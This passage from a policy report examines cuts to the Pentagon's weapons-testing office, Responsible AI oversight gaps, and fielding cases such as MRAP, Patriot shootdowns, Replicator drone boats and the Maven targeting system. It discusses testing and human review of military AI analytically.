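| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
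| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other sources give different counts of the original staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 126 civilian positions, of which 106 were filled. CBS News gives 118 civilians, and a defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff. The table may leave out positions in units that the office abolished, which would explain part of the gap between its count of 89 and Breaking Defense's 126. By January 2026, the office had lost 49 percent of its authorized civilian positions if it started with 89, or 64 percent if it started with 126.

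The recovery from 30 to 45 was uneven. The cyber program regained almost all its positions, but the land warfare area regained only one of the 15 it had lost. The naval area had eight positions, down from 15, although the largest drone purchases in the reconciliation plan are for the Navy. Military Times also reports that DOT&E abolished a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. That directorate's work presumably included AI, but the positions listed for the remaining areas do not show how many AI specialists the office kept.

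The table also omits contractors. Air & Space Forces Magazine estimated that there were 100 to 200 of them, working for organizations such as MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center. By that estimate, the office lost more contractors when their contracts ended than it lost staff through dismissals.

### What the smaller office could no longer do

DOT&E's action officers, who each follow a set of weapon programs, told GAO that they had been given more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They singled out a gap in electronic warfare expertise, which covers jamming an enemy's radios and protecting one's own. The gap is serious for drones because jamming can cut the link between an operator and a drone that normally waits for the operator's approval. A test officer who knows little about jamming may not insist on a trial that shows what the drone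 does when that happens.

DOT&E's action officers also lost access to the office's raw test data for about two months when work stopped on its contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which stored the data. Some of them were trying to take over programs from departed colleagues at the time. Old data is especially useful with AI, because testers need the previous version's results to tell whether a retrained model has become worse. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own data repository.

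The office also lost secure workspace, which made classified programs harder to oversee. This affects several of the AI and drone lines in the reconciliation plan, because some of their details are classified.

DOT&E also lost senior staff. Its deputy directors used to come from the Senior Executive Service and ranked roughly with two-star generals. The office replaced them with action officers one level below, who took on the deputies' duties on top of their own and had no supervisory authority. An officer of that rank may find it harder to tell a general that a test plan is inadequate. The present director, Amy Henninger, told GAO that she was working to turn the jobs into senior supervisory positions, though still at the lower level.

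GAO did find some benefits. The changes streamlined some processes, and DOT&E created a technical director post and a combined area for space and strategic weapons. A smaller office could be an improvement if it has dropped duplicate reviews and kept the people who understand the hardest systems. The action officers' accounts suggest that this did not happen. They had watched their colleagues lose their jobs and may have been inclined to see the worst, but the figures on positions do not depend on their opinions.

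### Ninety-two fewer programs

DOT&E keeps a list of the programs whose testing it oversees. The list had between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal 2021 to 2024. GAO found that it then fell from 265 to 173 in a single year. The advocacy group POGO gives lower figures, a drop from 251 to 152, because it counts only programs whose operational testing DOT&E oversees.

Some removals were unrelated to staffing. A few programs had finished their tests, and others had been canceled or merged. DOT&E decided that it no longer needed to oversee the rest. A finished program should come off the list, so the drop of 92 overstates the loss of oversight. But staffing probably played some part, given the timing, since the list had barely changed in the previous two years. According to POGO, one of the programs removed was the Army's Next Generation Squad Weapon, which includes a new rifle.

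A rough calculation shows whether the shorter list made up for the smaller staff. Suppose each civilian position supplies 200 working days a year, spread evenly across the list:

- Before the order, 89 positions and 265 programs allow 67 days per program.
- With 30 positions and 173 programs, the figure is 35 days.
- With 45 positions and 173 programs, it is 52 days.

The programs that stayed on the list therefore got about 23 percent less attention than before, even after the partial recovery. If the office started with 126 positions, the reduction is about 45 percent. This calculation assumes that administrative staff work as reviewers and that every program is equally demanding. It also leaves out military staff and contractors.

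DOT&E does not oversee most middle-tier programs. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more of them. As of February 2026, 15 of about 110 were on its oversight list. Pentagon policy still requires the other 95 or so to do operational testing, but DOT&E does not have to approve their test strategies. Action officers worried that the services could choose the middle tier for this reason.

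The law that created the office does not explicitly require it to oversee middle-tier programs, and GAO asked whether Congress should add such a requirement. This would stop the office from dropping these programs whenever it was short of staff. But if DOT&E took on all 95 with its January 2026 staff, the average calculated above would fall to about 34 days per program, slightly below the low point of June 2025. Without more staff, the requirement could therefore reduce the oversight each program receives. GAO raised a similar question about classified programs, which the law also does not list explicitly.

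The list has become much harder for outsiders to follow. According to POGO, the current version is behind a login for government staff and contractors. When DOT&E removed the links to its old annual reports in July 2026, the department called it "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". The reports were unclassified, and the law requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version each year. POGO found in August that anyone who knew the files' addresses could still open them on the Pentagon's website, which makes the security argument hard to accept.

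### Whether the services' testers can fill the gap

The Pentagon responded that the Army, Navy and Air Force can do more of the checking themselves. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the order "returns DOT&E to its statutory intent as an oversight body" and gives the services "greater trust", DefenseScoop reported.

The services' own test agencies already conduct most operational tests. If DOT&E stops overseeing a drone, the Navy's test agency can still try it at sea with ordinary sailors and report what goes wrong.

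William LaPlante, the Pentagon's top weapons buyer under President Biden, doubted that the services' testers had enough influence. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Air Force's test center may not "have the clout" to get a fault fixed. DOT&E, which he called "the hammer", could embarrass a service by reporting the fault to Congress. A service's test agency answers to the same leaders who want the weapon. In 2015, GAO found that DOT&E generally had valid concerns in its disputes with the services, which supports LaPlante's view.

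The services may also be losing testers. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), members of both armed services committees asked Hegseth how his plans accounted for "the military services reducing their test and evaluation capabilities". The letter gives no figures for those reductions. Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* reports that the Defense Department as a whole lost about 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total, and had no plan to assess the effects.

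The letter adds that neither the department nor the services had carried out any of the 13 recommendations in GAO's December 2025 review of test policy. So the services had more responsibility for testing while the gaps GAO found in the rules remained.

Henninger, who became director on March 23, 2026, has argued for using technology to make up some of the lost capacity. Defense One (2025) reported that at her confirmation hearing in July 2025 she promised to push for automation everywhere she could, but not at the expense of live testing. In her written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger*, she proposed making more use of credible simulations and having digital tools take over routine tasks. She also wanted DOT&E to help shape programs from the beginning and testers to work continuously on middle-tier programs.

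These plans suit AI, which changes too often for one large test at the end. Software can sort test data and compare a new model with an old one far faster than a person. It is less useful for work that depends on judgment or authority, such as noticing that a test left out the conditions in which troops will fight, or persuading a service to repeat the test. Early involvement also takes more staff time, because an officer has to follow a program for years rather than review its final plan.

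The former official quoted by DefenseScoop said the cuts could also slow programs down. Major programs still need the director to approve their test plans in writing. With fewer people to read the plans, the office may take longer to approve them or review them less thoroughly. GAO's published findings don't include approval times from before and after the order, so it is unclear which has happened.

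Congress has pushed back against the reorganization of DOT&E. Section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defense policy law requires the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, including for outside research centers. Appropriators also gave the office 60 days from the passage of the 2026 spending law to report on how the reorganization had affected testing. As of May 2026, it had not sent the report. GAO made no formal recommendations in its June review, and the department responded only with technical comments. DOT&E was then analyzing its workload in response to questions from Congress.

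### Fewer overseers as spending peaked

Hegseth signed the order more than a month before Congress created the reconciliation funds, so the rush to commit that money cannot have caused the cuts. The cuts and the rush did later overlap. In January 2026 DOT&E had about half or fewer of its former civilian positions, and obligations peaked between July and September. GAO's staffing figures end before that peak, but in August the lawmakers were still asking Hegseth to reverse the cuts.

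Most systems bought that summer were not ready for operational testing when officials signed the contracts. At that stage, programs needed testers' advice on contract terms, such as which training data the government should be able to see and how many prototypes to set aside for trials. An office with too few action officers can advise fewer programs. Its staffing in 2027 and 2028 will probably matter more for the tests themselves, because many of the drones bought in the rush will reach test ranges then. If DOT&E rebuilds its staff by then, it could still examine the drones properly, but it could not easily obtain contract terms that nobody had requested.

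The two causes should produce different patterns of damage. If the staff cuts weaken testing, the damage should be greatest in areas that lost the most staff, such as land warfare, regardless of what kind of money paid for the weapon. Any damage from spending deadlines should depend instead on when each program's money expires. No published audit has compared programs in either way.

GAO also has not linked the cuts to a weapon that failed in the field. It warned of a greater risk that troops will receive weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls. The absence of known cases is less reassuring than it sounds, because a smaller test office will also document fewer faults. Still, a weapon can work well even if DOT&E does not observe its tests.

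### The small team for responsible AI

DOT&E oversees the testing of weapons, some of which contain AI. A separate part of the Pentagon tries to make all kinds of AI, from target recognition to office tools, trustworthy, an approach the department calls Responsible AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, the department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, added six guidelines, or tenets, in 2021, and divided the work of applying them into 64 tasks in 2022. The tenets call for oversight, verification and monitoring of AI in use, among other things.

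The tenets are weaker than the rules for operational testing. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review for GAO, told NPR that they come from a memorandum, not a department instruction. They are also not meant to slow the adoption of AI. The 2022 plan assumes that people adopt AI faster when they trust it. This is plausible, since a commander who has seen good test results has less reason to leave a tool switched off.

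The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the work, while the services and agencies carry it out in their own projects. The office must both promote AI and oversee its use, so it lacks the independence that the law gives DOT&E. In August 2025 the Pentagon made the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. Some analysts thought the move could signal less attention to AI and create new bureaucratic barriers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*.

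The office's Responsible AI Division got permission in 2023 to employ ten people, including an AI ethicist. It had three as of February 2026, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by then, and officials thought the true number was higher. Even ten people could not examine that many systems closely, but the division can supply guidance, tools and training that project teams use for their own checks. With only three people, it can supply less of this support.

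Four years after the department issued its 2022 plan, 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were still incomplete, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The tasks differ in importance, so the 55 percent completion rate does not measure how close the Pentagon was to safe AI.

A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, four parts of the department ran into problems that they thought the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had difficulty learning what others were doing as it set up its own oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council has resumed meeting, but it has no charter that sets how often it must meet. The gap began before Hegseth's staff cuts and the reconciliation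 law, so neither can explain why it started.

### Ten AI projects

GAO also asked ten military services, agencies and commands about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

| Subject | Answers, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Project requirements that match the tenets | Four had none |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven planned it, three did not know |
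| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Bodies to oversee AI | Nine had created them in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to establish them in guidance |

NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) highlighted the six projects with identified risks. Identifying a risk is partly a good sign, because it shows that someone looked for one. The four projects with no identified risks may be safer, simpler, or at an early stage, or their teams may not have looked hard enough.

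The answers on monitoring are more worrying, because an AI system can become less accurate without its users noticing. A team that does not know whether anyone will monitor its system probably has no firm plan or budget for it. Monitoring also needs money every year after the purchase, which a one-time rush to sign contracts does not provide.

In the survey, the Marine Corps said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where some of the most sensitive military AI runs. The Air Force said that too little information was available about the data, algorithms or characteristics of companies' proprietary models. The Air Force's comment is direct evidence of the access problem in the contract link, although it did not blame the problem on a spending deadline.

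The survey cannot show how common these problems are, because it covered only 10 of the 378 projects, and GAO warned against generalizing from them. The answers date from June to August 2025, months before the offices received most of the reconciliation money, so they describe oversight before the rush to spend it.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The department agreed with both recommendations in an email but had carried out neither by October 22. In January, Hegseth had expressed different priorities, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He may be right about a tool that drafts memos, but for a system that recommends targets, it depends on how imperfect the system is, and the department needs tests and monitoring to find that out.

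### Earlier advice on buying and counting AI

Earlier audits had found several of these weaknesses. In 2023 GAO found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI, even though it was already using AI in areas such as naval training, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Needs AI Acquisition Guidance, GAO Says*. In May 2025 the department told GAO that a draft decision aid was under internal review. The department was also still preparing information on access to training data.

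The delay matters for contracts. Testers are supposed to help secure access to models and training data, but contracting officers write the contracts. If the guidance was still unfinished in the summer of 2026, an officer with a week left to buy an image classifier had no standard department-wide advice on which data rights to ask for. Such advice would help most when time is short, because the officer could copy tested terms instead of writing new ones.

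GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) urged federal agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. Officials at the Defense Department and four other agencies described difficulties with contract terms, data rights, early testing and finding experts. They also listed traditional acquisition timeframes among the difficulties, which suggests they saw slow buying as a problem alongside weak testing.

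The Pentagon has acted on some of GAO's advice. After a 2022 audit of its AI strategy and inventory, it set up a yearly check on whether the strategy needed an update, which satisfied GAO. Progress on the workforce has been slower. One plan for the emerging AI workforce had a target date of September 2026, but the department said it needed more money, and by September 2025 it had sent GAO no further information. GAO's earlier recommendations on the AI workforce and collaboration were still open in May 2026, and GAO has now suggested that Congress order the department to carry them out.

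Gaps in the Defense Department's AI inventory still make the effects of spending deadlines hard to study. Other federal agencies must submit lists of their AI uses, but the department is exempt, and the figure of 378 projects comes from its own incomplete count. To compare AI bought in September with AI bought in March, a researcher would first have to work out which of the Pentagon's contracts were for AI.

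## Cases of systems fielded quickly

Researchers who can't compare rushed AI purchases with unhurried ones can still follow individual systems from the decision to hurry to the results. Four useful cases are an armored truck, an air defense system, a drone program and a targeting system. For each, researchers can ask what set the pace, what testers had tried beforehand, what happened in use, and whether a spending deadline played any part. Auditors and journalists looked at these systems because they were large or because something went wrong, so the cases can show how speed leads to success or harm, but not how often.

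### Armored trucks for Iraq and Afghanistan

The Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicle (MRAP) is a truck built to protect its crew from roadside bombs. By July 2008, homemade bombs accounted for about 75 percent of casualties in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles*, Sullivan (2009) told Congress that GAO considered the fast purchase a success.

The military bought MRAP armored trucks because of the threat from bombs, but it moved slowly at first. Marine commanders reported an urgent need for better armor in February 2005. The Marine Corps chose Humvees with added armor and did not sign its first MRAP contract until 21 months after the request. The first trucks arrived three months after that. Most of the early delay therefore came from deciding what to buy, before there was anything to test. In May 2007 the defense secretary made the MRAP the Pentagon's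 highest-priority purchase.

Testing and buying then went forward in stages. The Marine Corps signed contracts with nine companies but at first ordered only four trucks from each, for ballistic and driving tests. It ended two of the contracts because one company could not deliver its trucks in time and another's trucks did not meet the minimum requirements. It then ordered 395 trucks from five of the remaining companies and placed larger orders as more results came in. Testers focused first on whether the armor protected the crew, and left longer endurance runs and rarer threats for later.

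The Navy's acquisition chief had told the program to hurry without skipping any mandatory step. The steps overlapped instead. Delivery figures from GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008) show by how much:

| Date | Trucks delivered so far | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 871 | Not yet begun |
| March 2008 | 6,997 | Under way |
| May 2008 | 9,121 | Finished for four of five companies |

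The government bought trucks while they were still being tested, and it never fielded 110 of them, from two companies, because early tests found too many problems. Those were less than 1 percent of the 14,173 trucks ordered by then. The driving tests were more worrying, since they found shortcomings in reliability, handling and safety in every company's trucks, and some of the fixes could mean changing thousands of trucks already delivered.

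Sullivan thought other programs could copy several of the choices behind the MRAP. The program used only proven technology, had few requirements, drew on competing companies, and had the government install radios and other equipment. Not every other program could have its top priority or nearly unlimited funding.

DOT&E's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* accepted that combat had made it necessary to field the vehicles quickly, but noted that "minimal testing" beforehand had left little chance to change the design. DOT&E judged two of the six versions unsuitable for operations, mainly because they were unreliable. The Army's evaluators had rated all six suitable, with limitations.

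The military kept fixing the trucks for years. They handled poorly off-road, so the Pentagon bought a new version for Afghanistan. Rollovers in Afghanistan and later live-fire tests showed that crews had trouble getting out. In 2017, a decade after the first deliveries, the Marine Corps was still fitting better doors and steps to its Cougar model, according to DOT&E. By 2013 the services planned to keep only about 43 percent of the 27,701 trucks produced.

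The number of lives the trucks saved is disputed. The Pentagon once estimated as many as 40,000. In 2012 a senior official called that number overstated, and new data put the figure for Afghanistan at more than 2,000, according to USA Today's *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs*. In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas US Army Operations*, the economists Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013; not the Sullivan mentioned earlier) found that moving units from medium-armored vehicles to the most heavily protected type, which includes MRAPs, did not appreciably reduce deaths. The Pentagon had rejected a similar argument the year before, citing classified data. Blast tests could show that the armor worked, but not whether a cheaper truck would have done nearly as well.

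GAO and DOT&E both attributed the haste to combat needs. Most of the money came from supplemental appropriations, which Congress passes outside the regular budget. Neither office reported that an order or a test was rushed because funds were expiring.

To repeat the armored trucks' success, an AI program would need a central requirement that a short test can check. An explosion on a proving ground is much like one on a road in Iraq, so testers could learn a lot about the armor from a few trucks, but they would learn far less about an image classifier from a few images. Even the armor results didn't stay valid for long, because insurgents responded to better-protected vehicles with larger bombs and charges designed to pierce heavy armor.

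### Patriot and friendly aircraft in 2003

The Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot had been in service since 1984. Its newest version, PAC-3, had completed operational testing before it deployed, according to DOT&E's *Director's Introduction*. The case is useful mainly as an example of gaps in that testing.

Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, found that the batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight clear successes and one probable success. In testing, PAC-3 had failed to demonstrate that it could fire missiles in rapid succession at one target, but it did so twice in the war.

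Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and its crews had learned to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack but was much less suited to airspace with so many friendly aircraft. Coalition forces flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged.

On March 22, a battery in Kuwait mistook a returning British Tornado jet for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Both crew members died. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes a chain of causes:

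- Patriot's computer used broad criteria based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the descending jet fit them.
- The jet's identification transponder, which answers a coded radio query to mark it as friendly, had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes.
- Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew saw only part of the air picture.

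The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command concluded the crew had followed existing procedures. The clearest sign of haste in the case is that the battery had to operate before all of its equipment arrived.

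Commanders then tried to add a human check by having batteries put their launchers on standby, so that the automatic system couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this contributed to the second shootdown. Radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at a battalion command post ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit a Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

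The operational test could not have exposed that misunderstanding. According to DOT&E's *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, only one simulator was available, so testers could examine only one battery at a time. They therefore could not test an order from a battalion to several batteries. After the war, DOT&E saw a need for one or two more simulators and for tests during large exercises with many types of aircraft.

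Patriot mistakenly shot down two aircraft in 41,000 coalition sorties, or one in 20,500. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was lower, testers would have needed about 61,000 sorties without a mistake, about 50 percent more than the coalition flew in the war. More trials alone would therefore not have been enough. A much smaller mock air war could have revealed the weaknesses if it included busy traffic, broken transponders and lost communications. Hawley divides the same two mistakes by Patriot's 11 engagements instead of by sorties, which gives an error rate of 18 percent.

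Some of the weaknesses were already known. The identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Hawley had warned about automatic mode in a 1992 paper. He reports that the Army nevertheless reduced crews' training and experience after the first Gulf War. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic.

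The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is less hopeful, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. The F-18 case partly supports that view, since the human check failed because the officer either didn't know or didn't remember what the order would do. Hawley adds that similar errors occurred in later operational tests of Patriot software, particularly when events didn't go as expected.

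Neither the Defense Science Board's public summary nor the British inquiry mentions a spending deadline. The closest connection is Hawley's more general complaint about how the Pentagon develops automated systems. In his account, program offices watch schedule and funding so closely that they rarely have the time or money to redesign a system when a late test reveals a fault.

### Replicator and the Navy's drone boats

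In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced a plan to field several thousand cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months, and this public promise set the program's pace. The program, called Replicator, was also a demonstration that the Pentagon could buy quickly. A history from Harvard's Belfer Center, which Hicks co-wrote, describes it as "intended to galvanize change".

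The Pentagon had delivered hundreds of drones by the August 2025 deadline, according to current and former officials who spoke to DefenseScoop (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former official for the same rough figure. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number is classified.

Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, reports that T.S. Allen, the program's former director, considered the mission accomplished. Officials told MeriTalk that hundreds of drones had been delivered and thousands more were on contract. That may be an achievement for a department that often takes a decade to deliver anything. But the goal was to put thousands of drones in the hands of troops, and the ones on contract had not yet been delivered.

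Two accidents in California that summer involved drone boats of the kind Replicator was supposed to help supply. The Navy has confirmed the first, which happened on June 23, 2025. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a spokesperson for a Navy command, who said a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of a harbor when the vessel "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled out the boat's captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy held a safety stand-down and began adding safety procedures. It did not say whether the command came from a person or a technical fault, and it declined to confirm the vessel's model. Four unnamed people told Reuters that the vessel came from BlackSea Technologies.

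Reuters obtained videos of the second accident. During a Navy test in July, one drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Rival companies BlackSea and Saronic had each built one of the boats.

The causes are uncertain. One unnamed person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures combined with human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy, BlackSea and Saronic declined to comment to Reuters. Two other unnamed people said the Defense Innovation Unit had paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. Such a pause would not prove that L3Harris's software was at fault. L3Harris would not discuss the contract but said it "stands behind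 the safety, integrity and capability" of its product. The Pentagon didn't answer questions about the causes or the contract, and described its drone trials as "competitive and iterative".

Trials are held partly to find faults before combat, and the two boats that collided in this one were empty. The number of boats already built is more of a concern. BlackSea was producing dozens a month at the time, and the Navy had committed at least $160 million to the company. The F-35's faults were expensive because its testing and production overlapped in the same way, though software faults usually cost less to fix.

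The reconciliation funds cannot have caused either accident, because offices received most of that money in 2026. The Replicator deadline is a more plausible source of pressure because it was only weeks away. However, neither Reuters nor DefenseScoop reported that anyone had skipped a test to meet it.

The trials are also relevant to what the Navy should buy. In a July meeting, Deputy Secretary Steven Feinberg questioned whether some of the Navy's autonomous boats were cost-effective, according to people briefed on the meeting. The reconciliation plan later included $1.53 billion for small uncrewed surface vessels, so the Navy had several months to apply what it had learned before most of that money arrived.

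### Maven in the Iran campaign

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence and helps military staff choose targets. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used it with Claude, Anthropic's language model, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. They cite Pentagon data for a total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days, and a book on the program for a rate of 5,000 targets in a single day.

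These numbers measure speed, not how many of the proposed targets were correct, how many the staff rejected, or how many strikes hit something they should not have. They also don't separate Claude's contribution from the rest of Maven's, because Maven is older than the language model it used.

The number of targets proposed each day gives an idea of how hard the checking was. At 1,000 a day, a new target arrives every 86 seconds. A hypothetical team of ten reviewers working around the clock could spend about 14 minutes on each. At 5,000 a day, they would have less than three. Assuming an error rate of 1 percent, also hypothetical, they would have to catch ten errors a day at the lower volume and 50 at the higher one. Central Command's actual figures for staffing and errors would be among the most useful evidence about whether people were exercising judgment or mostly approving a list.

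It is harder to establish what testers did before the campaign than how fast the system worked. A tool like Claude inside Maven may fall outside both the directive on autonomous weapons and the detailed procedures of the AI testing manual. Anyone who tested it would have had to go beyond the manual, and the results would probably be classified.

Kane and Chaudhry worry that the Pentagon is now making thorough testing harder. Its January 2026 strategy calls for adopting the most advanced models within 30 days of their release and created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. They argue that a short evaluation can defeat its own purpose, because operators may defer to a model that writes fluently and gives precise coordinates, or stop using one whose failures nobody has identified.

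The evidence cited is a benchmark called HalluLens, on which leading models gave false answers to 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. This is weak evidence about Maven, because the benchmark dates from 2025 and answering trivia from memory is a different task from ranking targets with intelligence reports at hand. A better test would give Maven old intelligence about sites that have since been correctly identified, then count the mistakes before and after human review. Thirty days might be enough for a useful version of this test if the cases and trained reviewers were ready in advance.

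Kane and Chaudhry think many of the barriers to faster adoption that the Pentagon removed should have gone sooner, but that it has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. In May it increased the number of companies cleared to supply advanced models on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff and facilities. Kane and Chaudhry also report that, despite its fast adoption schedule, the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

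Steckler (2026) writes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes on Iran but did not bring strategic success. This isn't necessarily Maven's fault, since a targeting tool can work well in a campaign with the wrong aims. But it does make the number of targets produced a poor measure of military value.

A spending deadline probably had little to do with how Central Command used Maven. The campaign had begun by early March, the same month the White House budget office released the reconciliation money. The 30-day rule sets a deadline for fielding, not spending, and it is unclear whether the version of Claude used in the campaign was fielded under it.

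### Learning from use, in Ukraine and elsewhere

The best argument for fielding a system early is that use can produce evidence no test range can. In Ukraine, soldiers use drones in combat every day and can discover a bad design within days, and manufacturers change later batches in response to their reports. The drones are operated by ordinary soldiers and face real enemy jamming, two conditions that operational testers work hard to imitate.

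Ukraine's drone boats show how much fielding a system quickly depends on its price and on human control. The boats are mostly remote-controlled and cost close to $250,000 each, Reuters reported, and they have effectively neutralized Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The US Navy wants boats that can move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars each. With $10 million, a navy could lose 40 of the Ukrainian boats while it learned, but only four boats that cost $2.5 million each.

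A remote operator can also often describe what went wrong. If an autonomous boat makes a bad decision and sinks, the only record of how it made that decision may be lost. Steckler, who interviewed members of the Ukrainian armed forces, notes that drones still need considerable involvement from their pilots. Ukraine's experience is therefore better evidence about engines, radio links and tactics than about autonomy.

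The Pentagon has learned from early fielding too. The Navy sent early models of a jet targeting pod to Afghanistan, where commanders decided not to use them in combat because the lasers were unreliable. Improved pods later supported dozens of laser-guided weapons in Iraq without a failure, according to DOT&E. The commanders in Afghanistan knew about the fault and could do without the pod, so the early deployment did little harm.

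A quick correction can be unsafe. The standby rule for Patriot launchers was also a quick response to experience in the field, and it helped to cause the second shootdown. Even in wartime, a new procedure or software version needs at least a brief test before crews rely on it. Slow correction, however, leaves crews using equipment with known faults, as when Cougar crews waited years for better doors.

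The Pentagon shares some of Ukraine's conditions. It is buying more cheap drones, much of their software is easy to update, and the Iran campaign gave it recent combat experience. But it lacks daily contact with an enemy who jams its drones and adapts to them. Results from Iran might not hold against China. Steckler also doubts that peacetime institutions will change quickly without a threat to the country's existence, and recommends dropping failed products sooner and rewarding people who report failures candidly.

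Fielding a system produces useful test data only if detailed records reach engineers who can change it, and that depends partly on the contract. A unit that buys drones in late September with expiring money may get them into use quickly, but if the contract includes neither access to the drones' logs nor a duty to correct faults, the manufacturer will not have to fix the problems the crews discover.

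## Safeguards suited to rapid buying

An office that has to commit money quickly can still limit its commitment in case the system performs poorly. It can order a small first batch, hold an option on the rest until tests are finished, and write the tests and the access testers need into the contract. Current law allows all of this when the money stays available long enough. Other safeguards would require the Pentagon to hire testers or Congress to change budget law. Hardly anyone has tried these safeguards on military AI, so the case for them rests on experience with older weapons, calculations about testing, and the gaps auditors have found.

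### Where Congress stands

Congress passes two main defense bills each year, an authorization act that sets policy and an appropriations act that provides the money. The fiscal 2026 authorization act already requires the defense secretary to request enough money for DOT&E and to tell Congress within 30 days about any waiver of senior review for an autonomous weapon. It also requires the department to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. None of these provisions sets a minimum number of testers or a minimum amount of testing.

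The fiscal 2027 authorization bill is not yet law. The House passed its version 216 to 212 on July 22, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier, and opponents in both chambers objected mainly because of the war in Iran. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with a Senate committee's. On December 4, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the final text might appear that week.

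The provisions below are therefore proposals, and the final text may drop or change them. The House provisions come from the version of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that the House Armed Services Committee reported in June, before the full House voted. That version includes a program for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *An original bill to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027* (2026) has sections on human oversight of the use of force and on security standards for AI agents. The Senate bill would also write senior review into law.

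The appropriations bill is further behind. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is dated November 15, more than six weeks into the fiscal year it would fund. Offices that depend on one-year money may again have to fit their purchases into a shortened year.

### Holding back $70 million

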